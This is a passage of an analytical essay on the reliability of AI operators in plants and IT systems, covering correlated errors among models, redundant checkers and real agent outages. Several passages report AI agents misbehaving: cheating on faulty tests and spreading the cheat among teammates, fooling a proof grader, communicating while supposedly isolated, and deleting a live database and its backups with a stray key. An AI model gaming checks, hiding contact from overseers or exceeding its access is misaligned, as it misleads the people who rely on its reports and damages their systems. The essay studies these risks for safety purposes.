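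Such errors would be easier to catch if the AI operator had to report intermediate results. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) notes that machine translation once worked in separate steps with checks between them, whereas a single neural network now does the whole job. An AI operator that went straight from readings to a valve command would also leave no steps to check between. If it first had to state its estimate of the water in the reactor, somebody could compare that figure with the injection flow.

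Sometimes the AI's action changes the evidence. Suppose an AI at Three Mile Island had closed the block valve and raised injection at the same moment. The pressure would have risen, but nobody could have told from the rise whether the relief valve had been leaking. Restarting a computer may also clear a fault and erase the records that would have shown its cause. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts an outage in which agents try to repair a failure, make it worse, and bring in people only afterwards. The engineers would have to understand both the original failure and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more. An agent that makes one change at a time and records it would cause less confusion but be slower.

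The AI may depend on the same power, network or cloud service as the failing plant. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists email, the Teams messaging program, the Copilot AI assistant and the Defender security software among the services affected by an outage on 12 November 2026. A company that relied on Copilot to investigate problems and Teams to discuss them could have lost both along with its email.

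An AI service's average reliability can overstate how likely it is to be available in an emergency. A service that is down for nine hours a year is available 99.9% of the time. If its outages were unrelated to plant emergencies, it would be down in about one emergency in a thousand. But if power cuts both start emergencies and disconnect the AI, it will be unavailable in all of those emergencies. A local copy with its own batteries would help, though the plant's owner would have to maintain it and might have to use a smaller model.

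Finally, if 100 plants use the same AI model, one software update can change the operator's behaviour at all of them at once. Owners can try the update at ten plants first, where a defect that shows up about once a year at each plant would appear after five weeks on average. But a defect that matters only in an accident that happens once in 1,000 plant-years has about a 1% chance of appearing in a year-long trial. Trying updates in stages therefore misses most of the defects that would matter in a normal accident.

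### Two diagnosers that miss the same fault

The obvious protection against a bad diagnosis is a second diagnoser. If each misses 1 fault in 100 and their misses are independent, only 1 fault in 10,000 will get past both. More faults will get past both if the two diagnosers tend to miss the same ones.

Engineers usually measure dependence with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in industrial safety standards. It is the share of each part's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. If *p* is the chance that one diagnoser misses a fault and *β* is the beta factor, then approximately

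*chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

The first term covers misses that share a cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. If a tenth of misses share a cause, the probability of a double miss is 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.001081, which is about 1 in 925. That is nearly 11 times as likely as if no misses shared a cause.

| Number of diagnosers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
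|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

A third diagnoser adds almost nothing, because shared causes alone make every diagnoser miss once in 1,000 cases. To do better, the owner has to remove shared causes or make each diagnoser more accurate. The table also assumes that a shared cause always makes every diagnoser fail. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares failure models that give the same results for every pair of parts but different results for larger groups, so an owner who has measured only pairs can't be sure how often three diagnosers will fail together.

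Two diagnosers can also fail together even if they share no defect, because some faults are hard for both. Suppose 99% of faults are easy and each diagnoser misses one in 1,000 of them, while 1% are hard and each misses 90% of those. Each then misses about 1 fault in 100 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss about 1 fault in 123, and nearly all of those are hard. Novel combinations of faults are probably among the hard ones, so a second diagnoser would help least in a normal accident.

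### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Owners who buy models from different companies may not get independent diagnoses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

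This last finding means that better models help less than their individual miss rates would suggest. Suppose the miss rate of each of two models falls from 5% to 1%, while the share of misses with a common cause rises from 10% to 50%. Each model then misses one-fifth as often, but the chance that both miss falls only from about 1 in 142 to 1 in 199.

A majority vote among AI models can fail when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected a correct minority on about 14% of them. Mehler would have been outvoted in the same way if the crew at Three Mile Island had voted.

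People's errors may differ more from one another than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. (A correlation of 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. This is a reason to keep a person among the checkers, but people with the same training can also share errors, as operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island did when they cut back injection.

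None of these tests involved diagnosing a plant. Experiments with computer programs come a little closer, because each program has to work in many situations. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

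Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. That figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

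A second opinion from another company's model is worth having, but an owner should not multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how much the models' errors overlap, and measuring again after every model update, because companies train on much of the same public text.

Even very different models can fail together if they receive the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives shared measurements, search indexes and software tools as examples. At Three Mile Island, ten different models that relied on the indicator light would all have concluded that the relief valve was shut. Putting a sensor on the valve itself would have helped more than adding another model.

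### When checkers can see one another's work

The calculations so far assume that one checker's mistake does not cause another's, which may not hold for agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

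Vaid found that agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

If two checkers were each wrong 7% of the time, independently of each other, both would be wrong in about 0.5% of cases. If the second were wrong 94% of the time after seeing the first one's mistake, both would be wrong in about 6.6% of cases, hardly better than one checker.

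Catching a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, but 59 of them still cheated. Warnings worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one honest agent gave a warning and 2 after a second warning.

The results don't apply to every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. In a plant, the equivalent of the faulty test might be an alarm that an agent can silence without fixing the fault, and nobody has measured how readily agents would copy another agent that did this.

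In another experiment, the cheating started without a planted cheater. tbreak, a technology site, describes a September 2026 study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, audited the false proofs or warned others, but they could not stop the cheating. A checker in a plant would also need the power to block an action as well as report it.

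The simplest remedy is to keep each checker from seeing the others' answers until it has given its own. An owner who wants to rely on independent checks also has to monitor that separation, because Vaid's experiments show that contact can make checkers fail together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, so checkers may be in contact without their owner's knowledge.

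### Outages involving AI agents

AI agents with access to working systems have already caused damage, though companies and reporters disagree about how much of it to blame on AI. The best-known dispute concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro change a system that customers used in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment," and a 13-hour interruption followed.

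Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said somebody had set the access permissions wrongly, and the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It also said that only one service, which helps customers track their spending, had failed, and only in one of its 39 regions. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common.

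Amazon's statement and the Financial Times story can both be largely true. Wrong permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. To find out whether AI made the outage more likely, we would need to know how often an engineer with the same permissions would have made that choice.

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). According to Smith (2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*), the company was PocketOS, and the agent was doing a routine task when it came across an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and its backups. Smith's account is secondhand and appeared on a programmers' site, so the details are uncertain.

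If they are right, the stray key resembles the shaft seal on the Dauntless Colocotronis, because it connected two things that were meant to be separate and nobody had included it in any plan. The backups failed along with the database because the same agent could reach both. Nine seconds was also too short for a person to step in. Bianchi and colleagues had warned that if people and machines make errors at the same rate, a faster machine makes more of them in the same time. They suggested a confirmation screen before important actions, which would have been useful here.

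Most of these incidents were probably component failure accidents, because an agent deleted something and the loss followed directly. The agents were also doing ordinary development work, not responding to an emergency. The incidents show that agents can do serious damage quickly, but they are weak evidence about how an AI operator would behave in a normal accident. Hochstein's predicted outage, in which agents make an existing failure incomprehensible, would be much stronger evidence.

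The Microsoft outage of November 2026 was closer to a normal accident. Microsoft denied that AI had caused it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made certain servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect was exposed when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The system then automatically redistributed traffic, which presumably put more load on the servers still working. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a system meant to contain such failures did not work. Software can evidently produce accidents like this without an AI operator, and an AI might have prevented this one by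 noticing the combination of conditions.

AI may have contributed less directly to other outages that month. Banks and government agencies were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to outages at several banks and the National Security Agency. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes similar statements to Congress, but they reached the press through unnamed sources. Government officials said the outages were not connected, but the pressure to install fixes quickly could still have been a common cause.

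The number of fixes makes the explanation plausible. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update contained about 1,400 security fixes in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage would rise from 16% to 75%. The number of pairs of fixes that might interact rose from about 14,000 to 979,000. Forlini quotes an executive who thinks the AI may not predict what else a fix will break, and the person who approves the fix may not either.

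Leaving the flaws unfixed could have been worse. A cybersecurity specialist told Forlini that the disruption was a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, and should ease once companies have fixed the underlying problems. If so, the outages are a side effect of reducing a larger risk, and it would be unfair to judge the AI by them alone.

### Accidents caused and accidents prevented

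Damage caused by AI is easier to count than damage it prevents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells security products for AI, and the count means little without the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* reports that the company's AI assistant found the cause of one outage 3.5 times as fast as its engineers, but Grafana sells the assistant and chose this single example.

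A proper comparison would also consider how much harm each outage does. Suppose a company has ten outages a year without agents. Agents would prevent six of them, but they would also take 20,000 actions a year, and one action in 10,000 would cause an outage. That adds two new outages, for a total of six. But Google's *AI in SRE* warns that an agent's mistake can spread further and faster than a person's. If each new outage did five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the total harm would equal that of 14 ordinary outages, compared with ten without agents.

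To calculate a net figure for real systems, researchers would need:

- the number of actions that agents take, including the harmless ones
- the length and cost of each outage, whoever caused it
- near misses, and repairs that failed before a person stepped in
- the model version, data and services behind each agent, to reveal shared causes
- a fair comparison with people handling similar failures

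Companies could compare agents with engineers by randomly choosing which responds first to each routine incident. Otherwise they would probably give agents the easier cases, which would make the agents look better than they are.

The other data would require companies to report their mistakes, and aviation offers a model. *Normal Accidents* describes a TWA airliner that hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, partly because of a confusing map. United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had no such scheme. Pilots and air traffic controllers had not supported an earlier national scheme run by their regulator. After the crash, NASA supervised a new one that protected people who reported problems from punishment in all but extreme cases, and it eventually received more than 4,000 reports a year. A similar scheme for AI agents would encourage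 companies to describe an agent's part in an outage before settling who was to blame.

Reports and trials could measure AI operators' net effect on ordinary outages within a few years because outages are common, but the worst accidents are too rare for this. To be 95% confident that AI operators cause fewer than one reactor disaster in 10,000 reactor-years, we would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one. With AI operating all of the world's roughly 400 power reactors, that would take about 75 years, and the AI would have to stay the same throughout.
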